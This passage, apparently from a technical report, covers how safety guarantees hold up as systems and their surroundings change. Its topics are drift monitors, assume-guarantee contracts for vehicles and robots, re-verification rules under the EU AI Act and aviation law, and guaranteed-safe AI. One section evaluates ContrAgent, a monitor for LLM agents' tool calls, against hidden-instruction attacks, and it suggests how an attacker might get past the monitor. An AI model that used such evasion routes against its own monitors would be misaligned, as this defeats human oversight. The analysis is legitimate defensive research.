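Here $n_t$ is the number of misses on day $t$, and 11.5 is halfway between the acceptable 10 and the 13 the operator wants to detect. An alarm set to go off when the score passes 15 detects the rise to 13% in about ten days, and false alarms are no more frequent than before.

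The system must compare its current miss rate with a fixed standard. An operator who compares each month only with the previous one would never find a rise of half a percentage point unusual, but after a year the miss rate would have risen six points to 16%. Monitors that keep recalibrating to recent data have the same weakness.

Even CUSUM does little against an opponent who knows its settings. At 11 misses a day, the score tends to fall back to zero, so the opponent could cause an extra miss every day for years and trigger only an occasional alarm. The specification therefore has to tolerate whatever the threshold lets through.

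### When others adapt to the fallback

Stopping can be dangerous, partly because other people respond to it. Many proofs nonetheless treat it as the safe option, since a stationary car cannot drive into anything. The following-distance rule lets the driver behind assume a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² stays within that limit, but a fallback that braked at 10 m/s² would break that driver's guarantee to preserve the car's own. A car that often stops without visible reason may also lead drivers to swerve around it, and a stop on a railway crossing is dangerous whatever anyone else does.

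People can also provoke the fallback, as pedestrians did when they tested the safety operator in Soni and Fox's experiment. Frequent use raises the risk of a failure even if each use is as safe as before. If a fallback fails once in 10,000 uses and a car needs it once a month, it will fail about once every 800 years on average. If pedestrians trigger it ten times a day, the average drops to less than three years.

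Engineers can treat the rate of use as another assumption and monitor it like the others. The response to an alarm about this rate has to be something other than stopping more often, such as taking a different route or withdrawing the car from the area until somebody verifies it again.

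## What if each agent's guarantee depends on the others keeping theirs?

In a line of cars, each driver relies on the one ahead not to brake too hard. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a method for proving that such a group is safe without analysing all its members at once.

### A chain of promises

Let $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle G \rangle$ mean that component $M$ ensures $G$ whenever its surroundings satisfy $A$. For two components, the basic rule is

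$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}.$$

Engineers prove the two claims above the line separately, and the claim below it follows. $M_1$ ensures $G_1$ whatever its surroundings do, and $M_2$ ensures $G_2$ as long as $G_1$ holds, so the two together ($M_1 \parallel M_2$) ensure $G_2$. For example, if the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the rear car never hits a car that keeps to this limit, then the rear car never hits the front car. In a longer chain, each component relies only on the guarantees of earlier components.

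Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, used the rule to build shields for teams of learning agents. In one simulation, ten cars drive in a line. The front car speeds up and slows down at random, and each of the other nine has to stay less than 200 m behind the car ahead without touching it. For most of the cars, no shield can guarantee this on its own, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can no longer control its own gap. Brorholt and colleagues therefore designed each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this, and the last car doesn't need the assumption.

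The cars do not have to communicate on the road, and separate shields take little time to compute. For a line of three cars, the calculation of a joint shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the largest permitted gap cut to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m gap permitted, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and each of the nine cars could use a copy.

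Somebody still has to find the right guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand and call an art. Their second simulation was a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, where no tank may overflow and the last two must never run dry. One of those two has an outside supplier too small to keep it from running dry, so the guarantee for every earlier tank had to include never running dry.

### Replacing one component

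A contract $(A, G)$ makes it possible to replace a component without proving the whole system safe again. Let the old component have the contract $(A, G)$ and the new one $(A', G')$. The replacement is safe if

$$A \Rightarrow A' \quad \text{and} \quad G' \Rightarrow G,$$

so the new component assumes no more than the old one and promises no less. The surroundings already ensure $A$, which gives $A'$. The new component then ensures $G'$, which gives $G$, and everything that relied on $G$ still works. Engineers say that the new contract *refines* the old one. The full definition, which Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, use, is slightly more generous, because the new promise has to match the old one only where the old assumption holds.

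Suppose a brake controller is guaranteed to brake at 4 to 8 m/s² in an emergency, assuming a speed of at most 130 km/h. A new version that works up to 150 km/h and brakes at 5 to 7 m/s² passes the check. A version that brakes at 5 to 9 m/s² would stop its own car sooner, but it fails because the car behind relies on the limit of 8 m/s².

Many components, such as a camera with a neural network, come with test results instead of a proof. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and suppliers' promises. The risks add up, as they do for certificates that share an error budget, so twenty contracts at 99% each would guarantee only 80% for the whole system. The tool therefore works best when proofs cover most of the parts.

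One test used a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. This proof covered 35% of the simulated scenes, so all the testing could go to the other 65%. After eight hours, the tool certified with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% at the same confidence without the manufacturers' guarantees. For a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the corresponding figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

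The gain depends on promises that Vin and colleagues assumed but did not test. If a supplier's update weakened one of those promises, the calculation would still give 94.59%, but that figure would no longer apply to the car.

They also argue that after a change only the changed components need new tests or proofs. This is right for a proof that covers every possible run, but test results only describe how often a component kept its contract in runs of a particular system. If a new controller brakes later, the car gets closer to the one ahead, and its camera sees different scenes from those in its tests. This endogenous shift inside a single machine can make the old test results unreliable even though the camera hasn't changed.

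### Promises that depend on each other

The basic rule requires a component that doesn't rely on any other, but agents often rely on each other. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each promises to keep left as long as the other does. Both promises are kept if both robots keep left, but also if neither does, so the promises alone don't guarantee that either robot will keep left.

A delay solves the problem. Let $G_i(t)$ mean that robot $i$ has kept left at every step up to $t$. Suppose that both start on the left, and that each robot's promise for the next step depends only on what the other has done so far:

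$$G_2(t) \Rightarrow G_1(t+1) \quad \text{and} \quad G_1(t) \Rightarrow G_2(t+1).$$

Both promises hold at step 0. If both hold up to step $t$, then each robot's assumption about the other holds up to step $t$, so both promises hold up to step $t+1$. By induction, both promises hold at every step.

Guarantees can depend on each other in this way when they are safety properties, because a broken safety promise has a first moment of failure, whereas a broken promise that something will eventually happen does not. Suppose each of two robots waits at a doorway and promises to go through some time after the other does. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise. To rule this out, one of them has to promise to go without waiting.

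Guarantees of this kind can still form a chain. In an emergency-braking example from Narter and colleagues, the controller guarantees that it will command motion again and again, provided the road is clear again and again. They adapted the example from a study in which urgent dangers and milder warnings were each assumed to be absent again and again. But the two could alternate forever and the car would never move, so the new contract requires moments when both are absent.

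The delay matters even for safety. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) gives a counterexample with no delay. A machine's output $x$ starts at zero and grows at the rate $\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is its input. As long as the input stays at zero, so does the output. If the output is connected to the input, so that $w = x$, the output can stay at zero, but it can also follow $x = t^2/4$, which grows at the rate $t/2 = \sqrt{x}$. On that second path, the promise to stay at zero holds at time zero and is broken at every later time, so there is no first moment of failure.

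To rule this out, Saoud and colleagues require at least one component in each loop to meet its guarantee for slightly longer than its assumption has held. Digital controllers often do this anyway, because they act on measurements from a moment earlier. The extra condition isn't needed for components whose rate of change varies smoothly enough with their inputs, if the contracts only keep values within fixed limits. The square root isn't smooth enough at zero, where it is infinitely steep.

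### When errors feed each other

Suppose two robots carry a pane of glass. Each robot's position error, in centimetres, stays within 1 plus 0.5 times the largest error the other has made so far. If both errors start at 2 or less, they never exceed 2, because $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$.

The factor 0.5 is the robot's *gain*. More generally, let robot $i$ keep its error within $b_i + \gamma_i E_j$, where $E_j$ is the other's largest error. Substituting one bound into the other gives

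$$E_1 \le \frac{b_1 + \gamma_1 b_2}{1 - \gamma_1 \gamma_2}, \qquad E_2 \le \frac{b_2 + \gamma_2 b_1}{1 - \gamma_1 \gamma_2},$$

provided that $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$ and both errors start within these bounds. This is a *small-gain condition*, like the one that made repeated recalibration settle. An update to the second robot then raises its gain, while the first robot stays the same.

| Gain of robot 2 | Largest error, robot 1 | Largest error, robot 2 |
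|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| 1.0 | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| 1.5 | 6 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.8 | 15 cm | 28 cm |
| 2.0 | no bound | no bound |

At a gain of 1.5, the first robot's error bound triples even though nobody has changed that robot. An engineer who tested the new second robot while holding the first robot's error at 2 cm would see an error of at most $1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 4$ cm, well below the second robot's bound of 10 cm when both run together. The refinement check would catch the problem, because the old contract limited the error to 2 cm under the same conditions. A short test of both robots together could still miss it. If both errors start at 2 cm, the first robot's error takes ten steps to pass 5 cm, even in the worst case.

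At a gain of 2, the product of the gains is 1. The errors might still stay small in practice, but the contracts no longer give any reason to expect them to.

Eric Kim, Murat Arcak and Sanjit Seshia extended this reasoning in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2017). A parametric contract is a family of contracts, such as "if your error is at most $p$, mine is at most $1 + 0.5p$" for every $p$. Their theorem recovers the classical small-gain condition and covers some promises about recurring events. In their example, they use it to prove that two connected stretches of motorway experience intermittent congestion.

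According to Saoud and colleagues, the theorem needs at least one component to satisfy its contract for some parameter value regardless of what the others do. Suppose the first robot's frame limits its error to 100 cm whatever happens. The second robot's error is then at most 51 cm, which limits the first robot's to 26.5 cm, and repeating the step brings both bounds down towards 2 cm. Saoud and colleagues instead start from small initial errors and argue forward in time, so they don't need an outer limit like the 100 cm. Al Khatib and Zamani use a similar condition for design, building a controller for each component separately and then checking whether the contracts are compatible.

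### Contracts for the tool calls of AI agents

Contracts can also apply to software agents that act through language models. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks an agent's *tool calls*, the commands it uses to send emails, issue refunds or change files. One contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. ContrAgent turns each contract into a small automaton that reads the calls in order, and it blocks any call that would permanently violate the contract. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

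A promise such as "send a confirmation after every refund" stays open until the agent fulfils it. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation is still missing. It can do this because sessions end, unlike the wait at the doorway.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, from banking to hotels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedures allowed some tasks but not others.

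| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The contracts therefore remained effective when the model changed, although the weaker agent completed fewer of the allowed tasks.

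The contracts did less well on recorded runs, catching about 75% of the 5,435 in which various models had broken the rules. Xiao and colleagues found that in nearly all the missed cases, the monitor had read the calls correctly but the contracts did not cover what had gone wrong.

Another test replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an email or web page. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In most of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted a false answer.

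These attackers knew nothing about ContrAgent, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against people who had studied it. ContrAgent recognises a suspicious address by finding the same text in the email or web page, and it does not track information that the model has rewritten. An attacker could probably get past it by spelling out an address in words and having the agent reassemble it.

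ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment. A contract can specify what one agent needs from another, but the software does not check whether several agents' contracts are compatible. Xiao and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Agents who have not agreed to anything

Pedestrians and most drivers have not agreed to behave as a robotaxi's engineers assume. An assumption about them, such as a top walking speed, therefore needs support from physical limits, a law or data about past behaviour, as well as a monitor that checks it while the robotaxi is driving.

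Other agents may profit from breaking a contract they agreed to. In the simulation with ten cars, each car aimed to follow closely. The shielded cars' best total distance score was 26,435, where lower is better. The best policy from a standard learning method without shields scored 16,854. Brorholt and colleagues inspected this policy and found that the cars drove very close together and risked crashing. An owner who cared only about this score would have a reason to switch the shield off. The theorem would then no longer protect the cars ahead, because their shields assume that the car behind will not hit them.

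*Optimizing Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design* argues that existing contract frameworks are not well suited to agents that pursue their own objectives, and proposes adding those objectives to the contracts. A proof would then also have to show that no agent gains by breaking its contract, which is the equilibrium condition from rational verification. Suppose an operator saves two dollars a trip by following other vehicles too closely, and inspectors catch one such trip in a thousand. Breaking the contract would still be profitable on average if the fine were below 2,000 dollars.

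People also come to rely on things nobody promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, who observed that if a system has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour it has. For example, a company might promise that its robotaxi will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but for years the car might never exceed 5 m/s². With the other numbers from the following-distance example, a following driver who has learned this needs a gap of only 28 m. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² after an update, that driver is 15 m too close. The update passes the refinement check because the written promise has not changed.

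### Several updates at once

The refinement check covers simultaneous updates if every new component refines its old contract, because each one then still supplies what the others need. The guarantees can fail when several parties weaken their promises at the same time.

Suppose the two robots come from different companies, and each has a published gain of 0.5. Each company develops an update that raises its own robot's gain to 1.5. Each multiplies its new gain by the other's published gain, gets 0.75 and concludes that the pair is still stable. After both updates, the product is 2.25 and there is no bound. Both calculations were correct for the gains they used, but each used the other robot's gain from before its update.

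The companies could take turns, so that each check uses the other's current version. With many parties this is slow, and one late participant holds up everyone else. Or they could agree on a permanent limit. If both promise never to exceed a gain of 0.9, either can update at any time without asking, because the product of their gains stays at or below 0.81. But they can then guarantee only that errors stay within $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ cm, even while both gains are 0.5 and the errors stay within 2 cm.

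Gradual rollouts cause a related problem because old and new versions run at the same time. If ten suppliers each have two versions in use, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Testing them all is unnecessary if every version satisfies its supplier's contract.

### Who must be told?

A company that weakens a guarantee has to tell everyone who relies on that guarantee. Each of them checks whether they can still keep their own guarantees and, if not, tells the people who rely on those. With the two robots, a person working beside the first robot needs to know about the update to the second. When agents depend on each other in a loop, the company that sent the first warning can end up receiving one, because its own assumption may now be false.

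If a component starts to assume more, the components it depends on must be checked to see whether they still guarantee what it needs. If it assumes less or promises more, no new check is needed, except perhaps for components that relied on behaviour it never promised.

All this requires a record of who relies on what. Vin and colleagues' tool produces one for a single machine by listing the proofs, tests and assumptions behind each claim. No such list exists for a public road, where the manufacturer of the rear car may not know which models its customers drive behind.

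The cars behind have to increase their gap from 43 m to 48 m before the front cars start to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The manufacturer of the front cars therefore has to announce the change in advance and hold back the new brakes until the slowest fleet has updated. Human drivers won't receive the announcement, so the manufacturer may have to keep the old braking limit for their sake, even if its own cars could stop sooner without it.

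## When must a system be verified again?

A manufacturer that plans stronger brakes can warn the makers of the cars behind, but many changes that undermine a guarantee come without warning. Regulators and engineers therefore set *re-verification triggers*, which are conditions under which someone must check the guarantee again. A trigger can be a date, a change to the system, an event such as an accident, or a measurement that crosses a threshold.

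### Dates

Engineers can occasionally calculate when a system must be verified again. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned that if a Boeing 787 stayed powered on for 248 days, a software counter would overflow in all its generator control units. The aircraft could then lose all alternating-current power, even in flight. A counter that adds one every hundredth of a second takes just over 248 days to reach $2^{31}$, a common limit for stored whole numbers. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days.

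Most official expiry dates are round numbers that cover very different products.

| Certificate | Longest life |
|---|---|
| A carmaker's system for managing software updates (UN Regulation No. 156) | 3 years |
| An AI system for a listed sensitive use, such as biometric identification (EU AI Act) | 4 years |
| An AI system in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (EU AI Act) | 5 years |
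| An IT product under the EU's Common Criteria cybersecurity scheme | 5 years, or longer if the national authority agrees |

*Article 44*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets the Act's limits on certificates from *notified bodies*. These are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products. A notified body can extend a certificate only after assessing the system again.

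The four-year limit applies only to certificates issued by notified bodies. The Act lists eight areas of sensitive use, and the European Commission's *Article 43* lets developers assess their own systems in seven of them, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Only biometric systems, the eighth area, may need a notified body. A program that ranks job applicants therefore has no certificate that would expire.

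The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment did not change the certificate limits or postpone the articles on assessment and certificates, but until the new dates developers have no binding requirements to assess a system against.

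A scheduled check catches slow changes that nobody noticed or reported, but only when it comes due. If checks are five years apart and an assumption fails at a random moment between them, it stays false for two and a half years on average before the next check. The check also has to use new data. An assessor who repeats the original tests on the original recordings will get the original result, however much pedestrians' behavior has changed.

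### Changes to the system

Whoever updates a system knows about the update in advance, so an update is the easiest trigger for verifying the system again before any harm occurs. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker must determine before each software update whether it affects anything in the vehicle's approval. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority. The carmaker must also identify which other systems in the vehicle depend on the software it is changing.

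The AI Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

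Ordinary changes can be hard to classify. Schnurr describes a shop chain that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the chain also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it staff records and adds a video-analysis feature, the modification is very likely substantial. But the personnel department could also just lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page. That can change who gets an interview, and therefore the program's risks, even though no code or training data has changed.

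US medical regulation lets developers settle such questions early. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the pass marks;
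- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company can then make these changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan still needs an application, and the FDA aims to decide on the most common type within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. A broad plan avoids more applications later, but the reviewer has to judge more changes before anyone has made them.

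Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from four vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward, and its alarm is more sensitive for patients A rated high-risk. A's vendor then recalibrates it on newer patients, within an approved plan, and its accuracy for elderly people improves. A given risk score now describes a different group of patients than it did when C's vendor validated C, so C may get worse even though nobody has changed it and A's update is not a substantial modification.

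Minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification, so Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically. Like a monitor for slow drift, the check would need a fixed reference, in this case the system as originally assessed.

Requiring a system to be verified again when its design changes can discourage improvement. Under the amended AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company can therefore avoid the requirements for years by leaving an old system's design unchanged, even if the people the system affects have learned to get around it.

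### Events

In aviation, one failure can lead to checks on every aircraft of the same type. The FAA issues an *airworthiness directive* when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers it likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Operators may not fly an affected aircraft unless they comply. The system depends on fast reporting. Manufacturers must report certain failures, such as fires caused by faulty equipment, within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred.

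Other fields allow more time. US medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or five working days if protecting the public requires urgent action. The AI Act usually allows 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if somebody died.

A fast response does not help much if it is too weak. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor readings led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but did not require a change to the software. That December, the FAA estimated internally that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, killing 157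 people, and regulators grounded the fleet. The FAA approved the corrected software in November 2020.

The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would respond correctly, without fully considering how several simultaneous alarms would affect them. The first directive had come within days of the first crash, but it again relied on pilots responding correctly.

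An event reveals failures that nobody thought to measure, but somebody usually has to get hurt first, and the most dangerous failures may be too rare to show up for years. A guarantee can also lapse without any event. For example, the car that keeps a 43 m gap behind cars with better brakes may drive for a long time before one of them makes an emergency stop.

### Measurements

Under UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, developers define *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator links a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim in the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. Developers choose the indicators and thresholds themselves, so following the standard doesn't guarantee that they are good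 ones.

The UN's new rules for automated driving take a similar approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle-rules forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. The rules are not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to governments on 30 July 2026, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Amendments are already under discussion, including an October proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to add an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet.

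A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a list of required evidence and an action. Suppose the safety case for a robotaxi fleet claims that at most one in 1,000 emergency stops by the car ahead is harder than 8 m/s². The fleet records 4,000 such stops a month, so on average at most four should exceed that limit.

| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Monthly number of emergency stops ahead that exceed 8 m/s² |
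| Threshold | 10 |
| Immediate action | Within 24 hours, increase the gap at 20 m/s from 43.2 m to 48.2 m, which is enough if front cars brake at up to 10 m/s² |
| Evidence for a new guarantee | Confirmation from a second sensor that the readings were right, and 3,000 new stops with none above 10 m/s² |
| Final action | Verify the system with the new limit, or return to the old gap only if the readings were wrong |

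If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, chance alone produces ten or more hard stops in a month about once every 123 months, or roughly ten years. If the rate doubles, the alarm has a 28% chance of going off each month and takes three and a half months on average to do so. A threshold of eight would shorten that average to under two months but cause a false alarm about every 20 months. Eight is probably the better choice, because the immediate action takes up only 5 m of road per car.

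If none of 3,000 new stops exceeds 10 m/s², the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 stops exceed that limit. Collecting that many stops takes about three weeks, during which the wider gap protects passengers if the new limit is right. But other drivers are more likely to cut into a wider gap, so the operator needs a second indicator to track cut-ins.

Measuring an indicator can reveal a change, whatever its cause, before anyone is harmed. But it misses anything the indicator doesn't cover, and the threshold has to allow for random variation.

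### A certificate that stands still

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, shows what happens when these triggers are weak. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and many government buyers require them. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes how evaluations fail, drawing on public records and experience as an evaluator in an accredited US laboratory.

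A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, as evaluated at one time. Both the version and the configuration start to change once the product is in use.

When a vendor fixes a security flaw in a certified product, customers can install the patch and give up the certified version, or stay certified and keep running software with a known vulnerability. Certificates can be extended to cover minor updates, but attackers exploit flaws faster than extensions are issued. If patches come out monthly and each extension takes three months, a customer who waits for certified versions is always about three patches behind, and one who installs every patch as it comes out never runs a certified version.

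The configuration changes too. An administrator might enable an outdated encryption method for one old device, or switch on a setting to trace a fault and forget to switch it off. Some products lose a certified setting when they restart. The certificate stays the same, and nobody receives a warning. Patel observes that it is nobody's job to watch for such changes. A certificate is designed for use at purchase, but people keep relying on it while the product is in use.

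Patel's main remedy is a command that reports whether a device is still in its certified configuration. Some vendors already supply such a tool. It would reveal changes that otherwise go unnoticed, but it would not help with the choice of whether to install a patch, because a patched device would correctly report that it had left the certified version. To address that problem, Patel suggests designing products so that security patches affect the certified functions as little as possible.

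If software changes every week and evaluating it takes months, the certified version is out of date by the time the certificate is issued. Patel considers two alternatives, though no scheme has yet made either workable. An evaluator could certify the process that produces new versions and test samples of its output, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. UN Regulation No. 156 already uses something like the first approach. Its three-year certificate covers how a carmaker manages updates, though the vehicle still needs its own approval. The second approach resembles the Simplex architecture, in which only the fallback and the switching rule need a proof.

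The study doesn't show how common these problems are. Patel's own experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the account of what happens after certification relies on published sources. But the choice between patching and staying certified follows from tying a certificate to one version.

### When people outside the system change

The rules on modification do not cover adaptation by other parties. Under the AI Act, a modification must change the AI system itself, so a pedestrian who learns to step in front of a robotaxi has not modified it. The FDA's plans cover the company's own modifications. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to consider other systems in the same vehicle, but not how the driver behind behaves. By contrast, the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes in human behaviour, along with changes in hardware and software,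 among those that can alter a robot's risks and undermine a claim that the evidence used to support.

One rule in the AI Act applies whatever the cause of the problem. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem in time. In principle this covers a biometric system that has become inaccurate because impostors have learned to fool it. But somebody has to discover the problem first, and the rule doesn't cover the many systems that have no certificate.

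The Act also requires developers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. Asking developers to state their assumptions about other parties, with an indicator for each, would close part of the gap without changing the law.

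The people best placed to see such a change are often not those who must act on it. In the hospital example, A's vendor sees its system's accuracy improve. C's vendor may learn that its system is missing more patients, but not why. Only the hospital sees both systems at work, and its staff may not know which risk scores C's vendor used for validation. Schnurr notes that the AI Act contains little on how companies tell one another about modifications. A company that modifies another company's system seems to have no direct duty to inform the original developer, and a developer with many customers may be unable to see what they all do with its product.

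On the road, each manufacturer sees only what happens around its own vehicles. An authority that receives reports from all of them could detect a general change much sooner. Suppose five manufacturers each record 4,000 emergency stops a month, and the share above 8 m/s² doubles everywhere. With the threshold of ten, each manufacturer has a 28% chance of noticing in the first month. An authority that adds up the reports can set its threshold at 32 and have about a 91% chance, with the same rate of false alarms. This works only if the manufacturers define and count emergency stops in the same way.

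Combining reports can also hide a local change. If drivers in one city learn to exploit one company's cars, the national total may hardly change, while that company's local operators might notice within days. An authority would therefore need figures broken down by place and vehicle type as well as the total.

### The cost of checking too often

A Common Criteria evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. Requiring one after every small change would delay security patches. Schnurr warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. This concern is real, although Apple, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from a narrower definition supported or contributed to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.

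A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a full check costs $c$, assumptions fail at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and running with a failed assumption causes harm worth $h$ a year until the next check. If the checks are $T$ years apart, and failures are rare enough that $\lambda T$ is small, a failure goes unnoticed for $T/2$ on average. The yearly cost is then about

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}.$$

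In this example, a check costs 200,000 dollars, an assumption fails once every ten years on average, and an unnoticed failure causes 16 million dollars of harm a year. The table uses the exact average delay because the approximation is less accurate for the longest interval.

| Time between checks | Cost of checks a year | Expected harm a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.40 million | $0.07 million | $2.47 million |
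| 6 months | $0.40 million | $0.39 million | $0.79 million |
| 1 year | $0.20 million | $0.77 million | $0.97 million |
| 5 years | $0.04 million | $3.41 million | $3.45 million |

Six months is about right here. A five-year certificate with no other trigger would cost more than four times as much in total, nearly all of it from harm, and monthly checks would cost three times as much, nearly all of it from fees. These figures are made up, and $\lambda$ is as hard to estimate as the drift rates used to calculate a validity period. But the best interval depends on $\lambda$ only through its square root, so an estimate of $\lambda$ that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two.

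The square-root relationship is also a reason to combine cheap checks with expensive ones. If an automated check could detect the same failures for 2,000 dollars, a hundredth of the price of full verification, it would be worth running ten times as often, about every 18 days. An operator could then run the full verification only after an alarm or a major change, or at a distant expiry date. In practice an automated check detects only some failures, so the expiry date is still necessary.

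Regulators can also reduce the work of a full check by limiting it to the parts that a change affects. According to Schnurr, developers already need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect under EU guidance on product rules. Limiting the check is safe only if somebody traces the effects correctly. In the hospital, the list of affected parts should have included system C, even though it belongs to another vendor and had not changed.

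## What does this mean for the assurance of AI systems?

A car or a hospital monitor does a narrow range of things, so its makers can write down most of their assumptions. A general-purpose AI model can write software, give advice and operate other programs, and nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for. Some researchers still want to give powerful AI systems the kind of guarantee that engineers give a flight controller, while developers publish reports based on tests and experience.

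### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues set out the best-known proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system could be opaque, but a verifier would have to prove that its outputs met a safety specification before they could affect the world. The proof would be relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

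Dalrymple and colleagues expect conditions to change after deployment. They note that a self-driving car's test record may stop applying if people get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They also expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which would be a very large endogenous shift.

They suggest several ways to deal with this. The world model can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification for every behaviour in the set, as in a pursuit game. A runtime monitor can check the world model and switch to a backup system, as in the Simplex architecture. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions, so it may still work when the main system's assumptions have failed. Operators can also deploy a system for a limited time,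 after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

A short calculation shows why a time limit helps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, the bound stays above 95% for 51 steps but falls to 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 95% for 1,000 steps would require a world model that is wrong on at most about one step in 20,000. Someone has to justify that figure, and this is hardest when the steps involve people or other AI systems that learn.

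### Can anyone model the people?

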